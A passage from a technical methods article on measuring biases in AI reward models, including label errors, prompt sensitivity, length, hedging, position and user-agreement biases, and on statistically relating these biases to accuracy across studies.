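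Which of the two models ranks higher can depend on how ability is measured. On RewardBench 2, the Llama model leads the Qwen model by 84.1% to 78.2%. On the question sets that Fein and colleagues used, the Llama model trails by 73% to 76%, according to the rough estimates in the first section. A study that relates bias to accuracy should therefore measure accuracy on questions with checked answers, and report its results with and without the Llama model.

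### A bad prompt can look like a lack of ability

A benchmark can have correct labels and still produce misleading scores. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found mostly low scores on the two hardest parts of ETHICS, utilitarianism and commonsense morality, but those scores depended heavily on the prompt.

For commonsense, the prompt was always "Is the following action morally acceptable." and the response was a first-person description of an action, so the reward model had to score the description as a reply to a yes-or-no question. Ghazaryan and Dönmez then tried a prompt that the descriptions naturally answer: "Describe, in the first person, an action that is morally acceptable."

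They also found that 806 of the 1,560 pairs in the normal split wrongly combined two unrelated stories from Reddit. They had paired neighbouring rows of the dataset that had opposite labels, but only the short items come in matched sets. The table gives accuracy for the original pairs and for 954 properly matched ones.

| Reward model | Original pairs, original prompt | Matched pairs, original prompt | Matched pairs, new prompt |
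| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INF-ORM-70B | 48.1% | 39.4% | 99.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 54.3% | 54.0% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-8B (older version) | 55.7% | 56.8% | 97.6% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 61.3% | 67.5% | 97.4% |
| InternLM2-7B | 76.2% | 89.3% | 97.3% |

Fixing the pairs alone lowered INF-ORM-70B's score, and the new prompt then raised it by 60 points. The 39.4% score already suggested a problem with the labels or prompt. A model that couldn't tell the two items in a pair apart would score close to 50%. On 954 pairs, 39.4% is more than six standard errors below that, which requires a consistent preference for the wrong item.

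Commonsense looked too hard for a bias study with the original prompt but is too easy with the new one. Utilitarianism moved from 42–59% to 69–79%, which is close to the range a bias study needs. Differences between models also changed, and INF-ORM-70B went from last to first on the matched pairs. A researcher who related the original scores to a measure of bias would therefore mostly have been studying how the odd prompt affected each model's scores.

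The better prompt barely helped on the long Reddit posts. The chance that a randomly chosen acceptable post outscored an unacceptable one was 55–63% with the original prompt and 58–66% with the new one, so the posts themselves are probably hard for the models.

Measurements of bias also depend on the prompt. On StereoSet, which contains stereotypical and other continuations of a text, InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a fitting but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. When the prompt asked for one more sentence, that share fell to 13%. On WinoGender, which compares sentences that differ in the gender of a pronoun, adding an instruction changed between 9% and 32% of the decisions. Some of those changes are noise. Many score differences are so small that scoring identical WinoGender texts in batches of a different size changed 2–20% of decisions.

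### Checks before calling a task hard

The first items to audit are those that strong models miss. If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a strong model answers 95% of the other 950 questions correctly, it will miss about 48 of those and disagree with most of the 50 wrong labels. About half of its apparent mistakes would then be label errors. Selecting "difficult" questions by how often models fail them would therefore give the study a higher share of wrong labels than the full benchmark has.

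A simple ranking works nearly as well as the full statistical model. When Land and Bikel sorted items by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the reference, 91.5% of the top 200 were mislabelled, compared with 95% for $\Delta\ell$. Both methods need a broad set of models. With 57 models, 97% of the top 100 items by $\Delta\ell$ were mislabelled, but the share fell to 85% with 15 models and to 71% with seven. A typical bias study uses too few reward models for either method, but Land and Bikel have released the answers of their 114 models and a list of suspect items.

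People should then review the flagged items without knowing which answer the reward model under study preferred. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* likewise passes its flagged questions to experts. Deleting flagged items automatically would build the strong models' preferences into the benchmark. If those models favor long answers, the deleted items would be the ones that expose a length bias.

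The next check is to score the same pairs with at least two prompts that both answers would naturally reply to. A large change in accuracy, or a score well below chance, indicates a problem with the format. As with selecting questions, the researcher should choose the prompt on one half of the data and use it on the other. Rescoring everything with a different batch size shows how many flips in the preferred answer are numerical noise.

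Estimating the ceiling requires a random sample as well as the flagged items. If the audit's rates hold across all 19,164 items, about 710 of the flagged items are faulty, as are about 550 of the much larger number the audit didn't flag. If a reviewer finds 12 faulty labels in a random sample of 200, the estimated ceiling is about 94%, with a margin of error of roughly three points.

If a share $m$ of the labels in two-way comparisons is reversed at random, the true accuracy follows from the measured one:

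$$A_{\text{true}} = \frac{A_{\text{measured}} - m}{1 - 2m}$$

If 6% of labels are reversed, a measured accuracy of 80% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 84%. The formula assumes that the reward model judges mislabelled pairs as accurately as the others. It would overstate the accuracy of a model that has learned the faulty labels, so for the Skywork Llama model it is better to skip the correction and score only items that a person has checked.

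## Measuring bias on tasks with known answers

Once the labels and the prompt are sound, a researcher can measure bias by taking a question with a checkable answer, changing one feature that shouldn't matter, and scoring the answers again. If the right answer scored highest before the change but scores below a wrong one after it, the feature outweighed correctness on that question.

The bias gap adds up these reversals. If $n_{-}$ of $N$ questions go from right to wrong and $n_{+}$ go from wrong to right, then

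$$\text{bias gap} = A_{\text{changed}} - A_{\text{plain}} = \frac{n_{+} - n_{-}}{N}$$

A reward model that loses 150 of 1,000 questions and gains 30 has an accuracy gap of −12 percentage points. Both accuracies come from the same questions, so differences in topic or difficulty can't explain the gap.

The size of the gap depends on whether the researcher edits both the right and wrong answers or only one of them. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), which tests language models as judges, another language model makes the wrong answers look better, for instance by adding invented citations, and degrades the right ones. If each edit moves a score by half a standard deviation, the margin falls by a full standard deviation. In the bell-curve model, a plain accuracy of 84% then drops to 50%, whereas editing only one side would lower it to 69%. Editing both sides lets researchers detect a weak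 bias with fewer questions, but the resulting gaps aren't comparable with those from one-sided edits.

Fein and colleagues ran four tests of this kind on their five reward models. Two tests alter the answers and two alter the prompt.

| Feature | What changes | Behaviour that counts as unbiased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | A right solution becomes much longer | It beats a wrong solution equally often at both lengths |
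| Hedging | "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" precedes the answer | Plain right, hedged right, hedged wrong, plain wrong, in that order |
| Position | The right answer moves through the list of options in the prompt | Accuracy is the same in every place |
| Agreement with the user | The user names an answer in the prompt | The right answer wins whichever answer the user names |

### Length

The length test uses full written solutions to GSM8K problems instead of multiple-choice answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and Fein and colleagues kept one right and one wrong solution for each problem. The right solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same language model then rewrote each right solution to be at least two to three times longer with the same final answer, and these rewrites averaged 477 words. Each reward model compared the wrong solution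 with the concise right one and with the verbose right one.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise right answer | Accuracy, verbose right answer | Bias gap (points) | Shift in margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | +1.0σ |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | −0.4σ |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | −0.5σ |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | −0.7σ |
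| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | −0.2σ |

DeBERTa has the classic bias toward longer answers. It can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they are about equally long, but it picks the correct one 84% of the time when that one is much longer. The four newer models are biased toward shorter answers. Their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

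The last column converts the accuracies into standard deviations, as described earlier, without changing the order of the models. The four newer models have a plain accuracy of 75 to 85% with the concise solutions, which is in the range a bias study needs.

Some of the newer models' losses may come from mistakes in the lengthened solutions rather than a penalty on length. Fein and colleagues describe checking the original solutions for correctness but don't mention checking the rewrites, and an eight-billion-parameter model can introduce mistakes when it pads a solution to nearly three times its length. Lengthening the wrong solutions as well would help separate the two explanations. A length penalty should lower their scores too, whereas a new mistake has little effect on the score of a solution that is already wrong.

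The penalty also seems to apply to padding more than to length in general. In a separate experiment, Fein and colleagues had a smaller language model write 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem, then correlated score with length within each problem. The correlation was 0.30 for DeBERTa but between −0.02 and 0.03 for the other four models. The comparison with the rewrites is imperfect because natural solutions vary less in length and the longer ones may be wrong more often. Still, the Allen Institute's model lost 25 points on the rewrites, while its scores hardly varied with natural differences in length.

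### Hedging

For the hedging test, each answer is a single sentence, as in the Canberra example in the first section. Hedging the right answer causes an average loss of 22.6 points, but the loss varies widely by model. It is 30.6 points for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, 27.1 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 23.1 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 22.6 for the Allen Institute's model and 9.4 for DeBERTa. DeBERTa's loss is small even though it performs at chance and so has many narrow margins that hedging could overturn. Hedging shifts its margins by about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with about 0.8 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

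On GSM8K-MC, all five models usually score a plain wrong answer higher than a hedged right one, which wins 25 to 47% of the time. On PlausibleQA, the hedged right answer wins 63% of the time for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 67% for Skywork-Llama-8B and 78% for the Allen Institute's model.

If both answers are wrong, the hedged one should win because it misleads the user less. Fein and colleagues report that all the models prefer the unhedged one. Their results by dataset show the same preference in 19 of 20 cases, often by a wide margin. On MMLU, for example, Skywork-Llama-8B prefers the hedged wrong answer only 2.4% of the time. In the one exception, the Allen Institute's model prefers the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA.

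A related test uses three levels of stated confidence instead of one hedge. Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each right answer, recorded which level scored highest, and correlated that level with whether the model had ranked the right answer first. A well-calibrated model would favour high confidence mainly on the questions it gets right.

The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for the Allen Institute's model, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 0.07 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and zero for DeBERTa. Skywork-Llama-8B therefore has the best calibration, although it also has the second-largest hedging penalty. A model can penalise hedging heavily overall and still have preferences that reflect its knowledge. However, these correlations pool all four datasets, so part of a model's correlation could come from favouring high confidence on the datasets that are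 easier for it, without distinguishing between questions within any of them.

### Position

Researchers had studied position bias in language models that choose from a list, but according to Fein and colleagues, nobody had studied it in reward models. In their test, the prompt lists four options, A to D, and the response names a letter and its answer. Each question appears four times, with the right answer under a different letter each time. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the four letters, in percentage points.

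| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | PlausibleQA | BigBench | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 26.7 | 19.8 | 15.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 9.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 10.8 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

These standard deviations understate how much accuracy depends on the position of the right answer. If four accuracies have a standard deviation of 27.7 points, the best and worst must differ by at least 48 points. DeBERTa does best when the right answer comes last, while the other four models do better when it comes first than when it comes last. Noise alone would produce a standard deviation above zero, but on the 738 PlausibleQA questions it would explain less than two points.

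For every model, the spread is larger on GSM8K-MC than on MMLU, by a factor of about two for the Allen Institute's model and about twelve for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Narrow margins between the options' scores would explain this. A reward model that scores in one pass can't work through an arithmetic problem, so its preference among four numbers may be so weak that position determines its choice. PlausibleQA needs no arithmetic, but its wrong options were chosen to be believable, which also narrows margins. Testing this explanation would require each model's margins on each dataset, which the paper doesn't report.

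The measured bias also depends on how the options are laid out. Fein and colleagues also wrote the options into a sentence ("The answer is either ...") and compared accuracy when the right answer came first and last. On arithmetic, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had a gap of only 4.4 points, although its accuracy must differ by about 30 points between its best and worst letters. Skywork-Llama-8B had a gap of 24.3 points on arithmetic and 1.8 on MMLU. The sentence version tests only the first and last positions, so it could miss a preference for one of the two middle positions.

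### Agreement with the user

In the fourth test, the user suggests a wrong answer by adding "I think the answer is ..." to the question. Fein and colleagues keep only the questions that the reward model gets right without the suggestion, though it may get some of these right by luck. The model fails if it scores the wrong answer above the right one, so the ideal failure rate is zero.

| Reward model | Prefers the user's answer when it is wrong | Prefers the user's answer when it is right |
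| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Fein and colleagues call the rate in the last column "progressive" agreement, but they use "progressive" differently in an appendix, so the two sets of numbers can seem contradictory. In the main results, the model already ranked the right answer first and the user names that same answer, so the ideal is 100%. In the appendix, the model ranked the answers wrongly on its own and the user's suggestion could correct it. Skywork-Qwen-8B scores 95.9% by the main definition and between 35 and 57%, depending on the dataset, by the appendix definition.

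The main definition provides a control, because a user who names the right answer gives the model no reason to abandon it. Skywork-Llama-8B still does so on about 11% of the questions and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on 16%. Some of their switches to wrong answers that the user suggests may therefore come from fragile preferences that any added sentence could upset. That explanation hardly applies to the Allen Institute's model, which abandons the right answer on 0.4% of questions when the user names it and on 58.3% when the user names a wrong one. DeBERTa favors the user's answer about equally often whether that answer is right or wrong, as one would expect from a model that couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

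The appendix definition, together with the rate of giving in, also shows whether a user's suggestion overturns wrong preferences more easily than right ones. For the Allen Institute's model on PlausibleQA, the suggestion overturns 70.1% of wrong preferences and 26.5% of right ones. For Skywork-Llama-8B on GSM8K-MC, the two rates are nearly equal, at 50.2% and 51.0%.

### The same bias on different tasks

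The rate of giving in depends heavily on the questions.

| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | BigBench | MMLU | PlausibleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 86.9% | 68.7% | 55.3% | 58.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6% | 55.4% | 50.0% | 26.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6% | 54.5% | 34.6% | 33.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0% | 30.5% | 23.9% | 11.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2% | 36.5% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

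The Allen Institute's model gives in on three quarters of the arithmetic questions and about a quarter of the factual questions in PlausibleQA. A researcher who tested only one of these sets would describe the model very differently depending on which set they chose.

Which of two reward models gives in more often can depend on the task. Skywork-Llama-8B gives in less often than Skywork-Qwen-8B on PlausibleQA (11.7% compared with 19.5%), but twice as often as Skywork-Qwen-8B on GSM8K-MC.

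A pooled rate hides this and also depends on how many questions each dataset contributes. Weighting the Allen Institute model's four rates by the listed numbers of test questions gives about 57%, close to the reported 58.3%. Using the 1,319 questions in GSM8K-MC's real test split instead of the listed 7,468 would give about 52%.

It is therefore better to report each dataset separately, and to test a bias on at least one task where the model has to calculate and one where it has to recall a fact. Even then, the datasets of Fein and colleagues differ in subject, difficulty and type of wrong answer, so the table can't identify which of these differences makes a model show the bias.

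### When the bias measure itself is saturated

A benchmark can have suitable accuracy and still be useless for a particular question about bias, because the model may already show the preference under study nearly 100% of the time. One aim of the hedging test was to learn whether a reward model penalizes hedging less when it can't identify the right answer. Fein and colleagues therefore split the questions by whether the model had ranked the plain answers correctly, then measured how often it scored the plain right answer above the hedged version of the same answer.

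| Reward model | GSM8K-MC, ranked correctly | GSM8K-MC, ranked wrongly | PlausibleQA, ranked correctly | PlausibleQA, ranked wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 78.6% | 61.4% | 71.1% | 55.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 100.0% | 99.4% | 97.5% | 82.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.0% | 78.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.9% | 99.6% | 84.6% | 23.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 87.2% |

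On GSM8K-MC, the four newer models prefer the plain answer at least 99% of the time in both groups. This shows a bias against hedging, but almost nothing about whether that bias is weaker when the models are wrong, because it could be twice as strong in one group and both percentages would still be close to 100. On PlausibleQA, the preference is weaker, and every model shows a difference between the groups.

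That difference is easy to overinterpret, because DeBERTa also shows it despite ranking the answers at about chance. Its preference for the plain answer is stronger on the questions it ranked correctly, by 16 points on PlausibleQA and 17 points on GSM8K-MC.

The likely cause is that both comparisons use the score of the plain right answer, first against the wrong answer and then against its own hedged version. If a quirk of wording raises that score, both comparisons tend to go in the plain answer's favour, so the questions "ranked correctly" will contain more of these cases even if the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

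On PlausibleQA, the differences for the three Skywork models are 12 to 16 points, no larger than DeBERTa's. Only the Allen Institute's model has a clearly larger difference, at 61 points, and wrong reference answers may account for some of that. The artefact's size varies with how noisy a model's scores are, so subtracting DeBERTa's difference from the others wouldn't properly correct for it.

Sorting the questions with a different plain wording would remove most of the problem. The researcher could sort them with "It's Canberra" against "It's Sydney", then measure the effect of hedging with "The answer is Canberra". To reduce the saturation, a milder hedge such as "I think" might bring the preference below 99%, and margins would show a difference in strength even where the percentages can't. A trial on a few hundred questions is enough to find out whether the bias measure can move in both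 directions.

### Tests that set style against quality

Other researchers start with answers that differ in quality and give the worse one the more attractive style. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents JudgeBiasBench, which covers twelve biases in this or a similar way. Nine apply to reward models that score one response at a time. Seven of these concern style, such as length, assertiveness and formatting, and the other two concern gender and race.

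The pairs come from HelpSteer3-Preference, so the "right" answer is the one people preferred. For the stylistic biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash removes the feature from the better response and adds it to the worse one. A stronger Gemini model then judges the new pair, and Zhou and colleagues drop the pair if the verdict no longer matches the human preference. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the remaining rewritten pairs and found that the better response was still better in 97.

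This filter removes pairs in which the rewriting changed which response was better, but it also removes pairs in which the new style misled Gemini. Of 500 length pairs, 291 remained. These probably have clearer differences in quality than the original set, so a bias is less likely to reverse a reward model's preference.

Zhou and colleagues measure sensitivity to bias as the share of originally correct judgements that become wrong. They include only originally correct judgements to separate bias from lack of ability, much like the filter in the user-agreement test. But like the one-way count described earlier, this share leaves out changes from wrong to right, which makes a large difference for some models. The table shows the three models that Fein and colleagues also studied, with all nine biases combined (3,004 pairs).

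| Reward model | Sensitivity | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Bias gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 11.4% | 270 | 200 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 11.4% | 288 | 243 | −1.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 23.3% | 588 | 161 | −14.2 |

The Allen Institute's model is about twice as biased as the Skywork models when measured by sensitivity, and six to nine times as biased when measured by the bias gap. Skywork-Llama-8B's flips in the two directions are so nearly balanced that the difference isn't significant (p = 0.056), and most of its 11.4% sensitivity may come from rewriting that changed scores in both directions. The combined gap could also hide biases that offset each other, such as a penalty for invented citations and a reward for length, so each bias needs its own count.

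The identity tests also need a control. They add a sentence such as "I am a woman" to the start of the better response and leave the worse one unchanged. Of the pairs the Allen Institute's model had judged correctly, it then gets 32.5% wrong when the sentence mentions gender and 39.3% wrong when it mentions race. A reward model might give a lower score to a response with any irrelevant opening sentence, particularly one that is odd for a chatbot to write. Without a neutral opening for comparison, the test can't distinguish that effect from a reaction to gender or race.

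### Why length bias changes direction between tests

JudgeBiasBench and the GSM8K test show length bias in opposite directions for the same models. The RM-Bench results match those from JudgeBiasBench. The RM-Bench columns below show accuracy relative to accuracy on pairs in the same style. Liu and colleagues at Skywork published the scores, and *Patterning in Practice* reproduces them.

| Reward model | GSM8K: right answer longer | RM-Bench: right answer more elaborate | RM-Bench: wrong answer more elaborate | JudgeBiasBench: correct judgements lost to length |
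| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | +12.3 | −23.2 | not tested |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | +6.2 | −15.6 | 12.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | +2.0 | −8.5 | 15.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | not listed | not listed | 38.2% |

All four models give a right answer a lower score on GSM8K when it is longer, but the three Skywork models are more accurate on RM-Bench when the right answer is the more elaborate one. The contrast between benchmarks is greatest for the Allen Institute's model. It has the largest length penalty on GSM8K, yet on JudgeBiasBench it misjudges 38.2% of the pairs it had judged correctly when the right answer is made shorter and the wrong one longer.

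These results can all be true because the tests change different things. The GSM8K rewrites pad a solution that was already complete. RM-Bench and JudgeBiasBench shorten the better answer, which can remove something the user wanted, as with the one-sentence recipe in the previous section. RM-Bench also adds Markdown formatting. A model that rewards useful detail and penalises padding would show this pattern without having a fixed preference for length. "Length bias" is therefore too broad a name for what any one of these tests measures, and a study should state whether it added padding, added information or removed information.

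### Accuracy on conflicting pairs alone

Some studies report accuracy only on pairs where style and quality conflict. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) test a method for correcting reward models on three such sets: the hard third of RM-Bench, the rewritten pairs for the seven stylistic biases in JudgeBiasBench, and Arena-StyleConflict, which they built from real conversations where people had voted for one of two responses. Arena-StyleConflict contains 1,000 pairs in which the losing response was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much formatting.

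Accuracy on hard comparisons alone is reasonable for comparing a model before and after a correction, but it isn't enough to measure a bias, because a low score can come from bias, lack of ability or both. Before correction, the five models in *BIASREDUCER* averaged 52.5% on the hard comparisons of RM-Bench. By domain, they averaged 85% on safety, 41% on mathematics, 32% on code and 26% on chat. A model that guessed would get 50%, so the 32% on code shows that style influences the scores. To tell whether style overrode any knowledge of which program works, we would also need the models' accuracy when the styles match, which the hard comparisons don't provide.

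A high score is just as ambiguous. In the original RM-Bench results from Liu and colleagues, RM-Mistral-7B and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct have almost the same accuracy on pairs in matching styles, 67.1% and 67.6%. On the hard comparisons, where the right answer is plainer, they score 34.9% and 69.4%. SOLAR leans towards the plainer style, since it scores only 57.5% on the easy comparisons, where the right answer is more elaborate. Its hard score alone would make it look unbiased and much more capable than RM-Mistral.

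*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) explains how a correction can produce such a result. Some reward models add up separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, with a negative weight on verbosity. When the right answer is the longer one, that penalty can outweigh its higher helpfulness score, so the model prefers the wrong answer. Testing only on hard comparisons would miss these errors and make the penalty look like an improvement. Researchers need all three accuracies to tell a less biased model from one with the opposite bias.

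Arena-StyleConflict has no edited versions of its responses, so it can't supply such a baseline. RM-Mistral-7B scores 20.3% on it and InternLM2-7B scores 50.7%, but even a perfect judge would score below 100%. If the longer response is better in 65% of conversations and voters choose the worse response 20% of the time, the longer response is better in 32% of the pairs where the shorter one won the vote. A perfect judge would therefore agree with only 68% of those votes.

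Adding pairs in which the longer response won wouldn't solve the problem. Under the same assumptions, the perfect judge would agree with 88% of those votes, so it would show a 20-point gap despite having no bias. Real votes show how a reward model performs on responses that people actually receive, but a researcher still needs two versions of the same answer to attribute a gap to length.

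## Relating accuracy to bias within and across reward models

A study can look for a link between accuracy and bias in three ways. It can compare questions within one reward model, to see whether the bias is weaker where the model scores the right answer above the wrong ones. This keeps the base model and training data fixed, but only describes one model. It can compare many models, to see whether the more accurate ones are less biased. This gives a more general result, but models that differ in accuracy also differ in age, size and training data. Or it can remove a bias from a model and check whether accuracy changes, which is the only one of the three methods that tests cause and effect.

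### Comparing questions within one model

The simplest version splits the questions into easier and harder ones and compares the bias gap in each group. A regression uses the full range of difficulty instead. For hedging, it could take the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1h + b_2d + b_3hd$$

where $p$ is the probability that the right answer wins, $h$ is 1 if that answer is hedged and 0 if it is plain, and $d$ is the question's difficulty relative to the average. The coefficient $b_1$ gives the effect of the hedge on an average question, and $b_3$ shows whether the effect changes as questions get harder. The left-hand side, the log-odds, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. This largely corrects for the fact that the same shift in margin moves accuracy less on easy questions.

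Both versions of a question share its topic and quirks, so the analysis has to keep them paired. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares proportions measured on the same items with the exact McNemar test, which is the sign test from earlier sections. A researcher can get a confidence interval with the bootstrap, which draws whole questions at random with replacement, recalculates the gap and repeats this thousands of times. In the earlier example of a model that loses 150 of 1,000 questions and gains 30, the gap of −12 points has a standard error of 1.3 points. If plain accuracy was 80%, treating the two conditions as separate samples would give a standard error of 1.9 points.

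### Why accuracy and the bias gap need separate questions

Because the bias gap subtracts plain accuracy, any luck in plain accuracy also enters the gap with the opposite sign:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A_{\text{plain}},\, A_{\text{changed}} - A_{\text{plain}}) = \mathrm{Cov}(A_{\text{plain}},\, A_{\text{changed}}) - \mathrm{Var}(A_{\text{plain}})$$

Suppose a reward model has a true accuracy of 80% in each of MMLU's 57 subjects and no bias at all. The altered wording flips 10% of the questions from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. Across subjects, measured accuracy and the measured gap then have an expected correlation of −0.56. The subjects where the model happened to do well on the plain version will look the most biased.

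Real differences between subjects weaken this effect but don't remove it. If true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 10 points and each subject had 50 questions, the expected correlation would still be about −0.28. With 57 subjects, a correlation beyond ±0.26 is significant at the 5% level.

Measuring accuracy on one half of each subject's questions and the bias gap on the other half removes the false correlation, because luck in one half is unrelated to luck in the other. Using fewer questions for each measurement adds noise. With 25 questions per half, noise in the accuracy scores alone would shrink a real correlation by about a fifth. Averaging the result over many random splits recovers some of the lost precision.

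A single question can't be split in two, so a per-question analysis needs a separate measure of difficulty. This can come from other reward models' answers or from the same model's answers to a different plain wording of the question.

### Twenty-four models compared

In the largest comparison across models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez correlated scores on the first RewardBench with their own measures of social judgement and social bias. For stereotypes, they used StereoSet and counted how often a model scores a continuation that contradicts a stereotype above one that fits it. For gender bias, they used WinoGender and measured how far a model's preference between male and female pronouns departs from an even split, in either direction.

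| Measure correlated with the RewardBench score | All 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on safety, morality and ethics | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |
| Avoiding all stereotypes, combined | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Size of gender bias | −0.09 | −0.27 |

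Models with higher benchmark scores are better at recognising safe and ethical answers, and they more often avoid racial and religious stereotypes. Their gender bias is no smaller on average, but the evidence for this is weak, because with 24 models a correlation of −0.09 has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.35. The evidence on racial and religious stereotypes is also weaker than it looks from the p-values (0.004 and 0.008), because Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested nine correlations. A strict correction for that many tests requires a p-value below 0.0056, which only the race result meets. The religion measure also rests on only 78 pairs.

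The right-hand column excludes 11 of the 24 models to check whether model type affects the correlations. These 11 are language models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so they are not reward models in the usual sense. They score a response implicitly, by how much more probable it became during training. Without them, the correlation with social accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.48 and is no longer significant (p = 0.10), so part of the original correlation reflects a difference between the two types of model. The correlations for race and religion become stronger.

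In a second check, Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only with others from the same base-model family, and the correlations for race and religion vanished (−0.06 and −0.01). Removing the four models built on Llama 3 lowered the original correlations to 0.34 and 0.39, neither of them significant. They conclude that a model's family predicts stereotype avoidance better than its benchmark rank does. Scores vary less within a family, which weakens any correlation there, so this comparison could have missed a moderate link. Even so, the results give no reason to expect that raising one model's accuracy would make it avoid stereotypes.

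### Totals that cancel and units that differ

Combining several biases into one number can hide them. The older Skywork-8B model prefers the continuation that contradicts the stereotype in 49% of all StereoSet pairs, close to the neutral 50%, but the share is 36% for gender, 42% for professions, 57% for race and 60% for religion. A study that correlated accuracy with the overall share would treat this model as almost unbiased.

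Two tests of what seems to be the same bias can also disagree. Of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined in detail, ArmoRM-8B has the most balanced preferences on WinoGender but the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet. Across 16 dedicated reward models, the sizes of the two gender measures correlated at only 0.38 (p = 0.15). A conclusion about "gender bias" and accuracy may therefore hold for one test but not the other.

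Raw reward margins are not comparable between models, because each model scores in its own units. The average absolute difference between the scores of female and male versions of a sentence, grouped by occupation, was 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM-8B. This does not mean that Eurus is more than 13,000 times as biased.

Shares of preferences don't have this problem. For instance, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) samples 64 responses that agree with a user's mistake and 64 that correct it for each prompt, then measures the share of prompts on which the agreeing responses get the higher average score. But a share doesn't measure how strong the preference is. To compare strength, a researcher can divide each model's margins by their standard deviation in that model, as the earlier illustrations did with σ.

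### What one unsuitable model does to a correlation

As a small worked example, the table ranks the five reward models in Fein and colleagues' length test by their accuracy when the right answer was concise, and by how much accuracy changed in either direction when that answer was made verbose. Rank 1 is the lowest value.

| Reward model | Concise accuracy | Size of bias gap (points) | Rank by accuracy | Rank by gap | Squared difference |
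| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 34.2 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 7.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 11.8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 25.0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 13.9 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

With $n$ models and rank differences $D$, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum D^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 22}{5 \times 24} = -0.1$$

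Across all five models, accuracy and bias seem unrelated. Without DeBERTa, the squared rank differences for the remaining four add up to 2 and the correlation becomes +0.8, so the more accurate models seem more biased.

Neither figure is evidence that accuracy and bias are related, because with four models, a third of all possible orderings give a correlation of at least 0.8 in one direction or the other. Even a perfect correlation would not be significant at the 5% level with four models, and with five, only a perfect one would be. Three of the four remaining models also come from the same developer.

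The example does show how much one chance-level model can change the correlation, and the choice between signed and absolute gaps matters just as much. If the gaps keep their signs, so that DeBERTa's is +34.2 and the others are negative, the correlation over all five models is −0.9. Before calculating anything, a study should decide which models have enough ability to be included and whether the direction of a bias matters.

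### Removing a bias and checking accuracy

Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, called activations. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in these activations that corresponds to a bias. For length, they take the activations for many verbose right answers and for concise right answers to the same questions, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is the direction $\mathbf{p}$. They then remove whatever part of a response's activations $\mathbf{h}$ lies along it:

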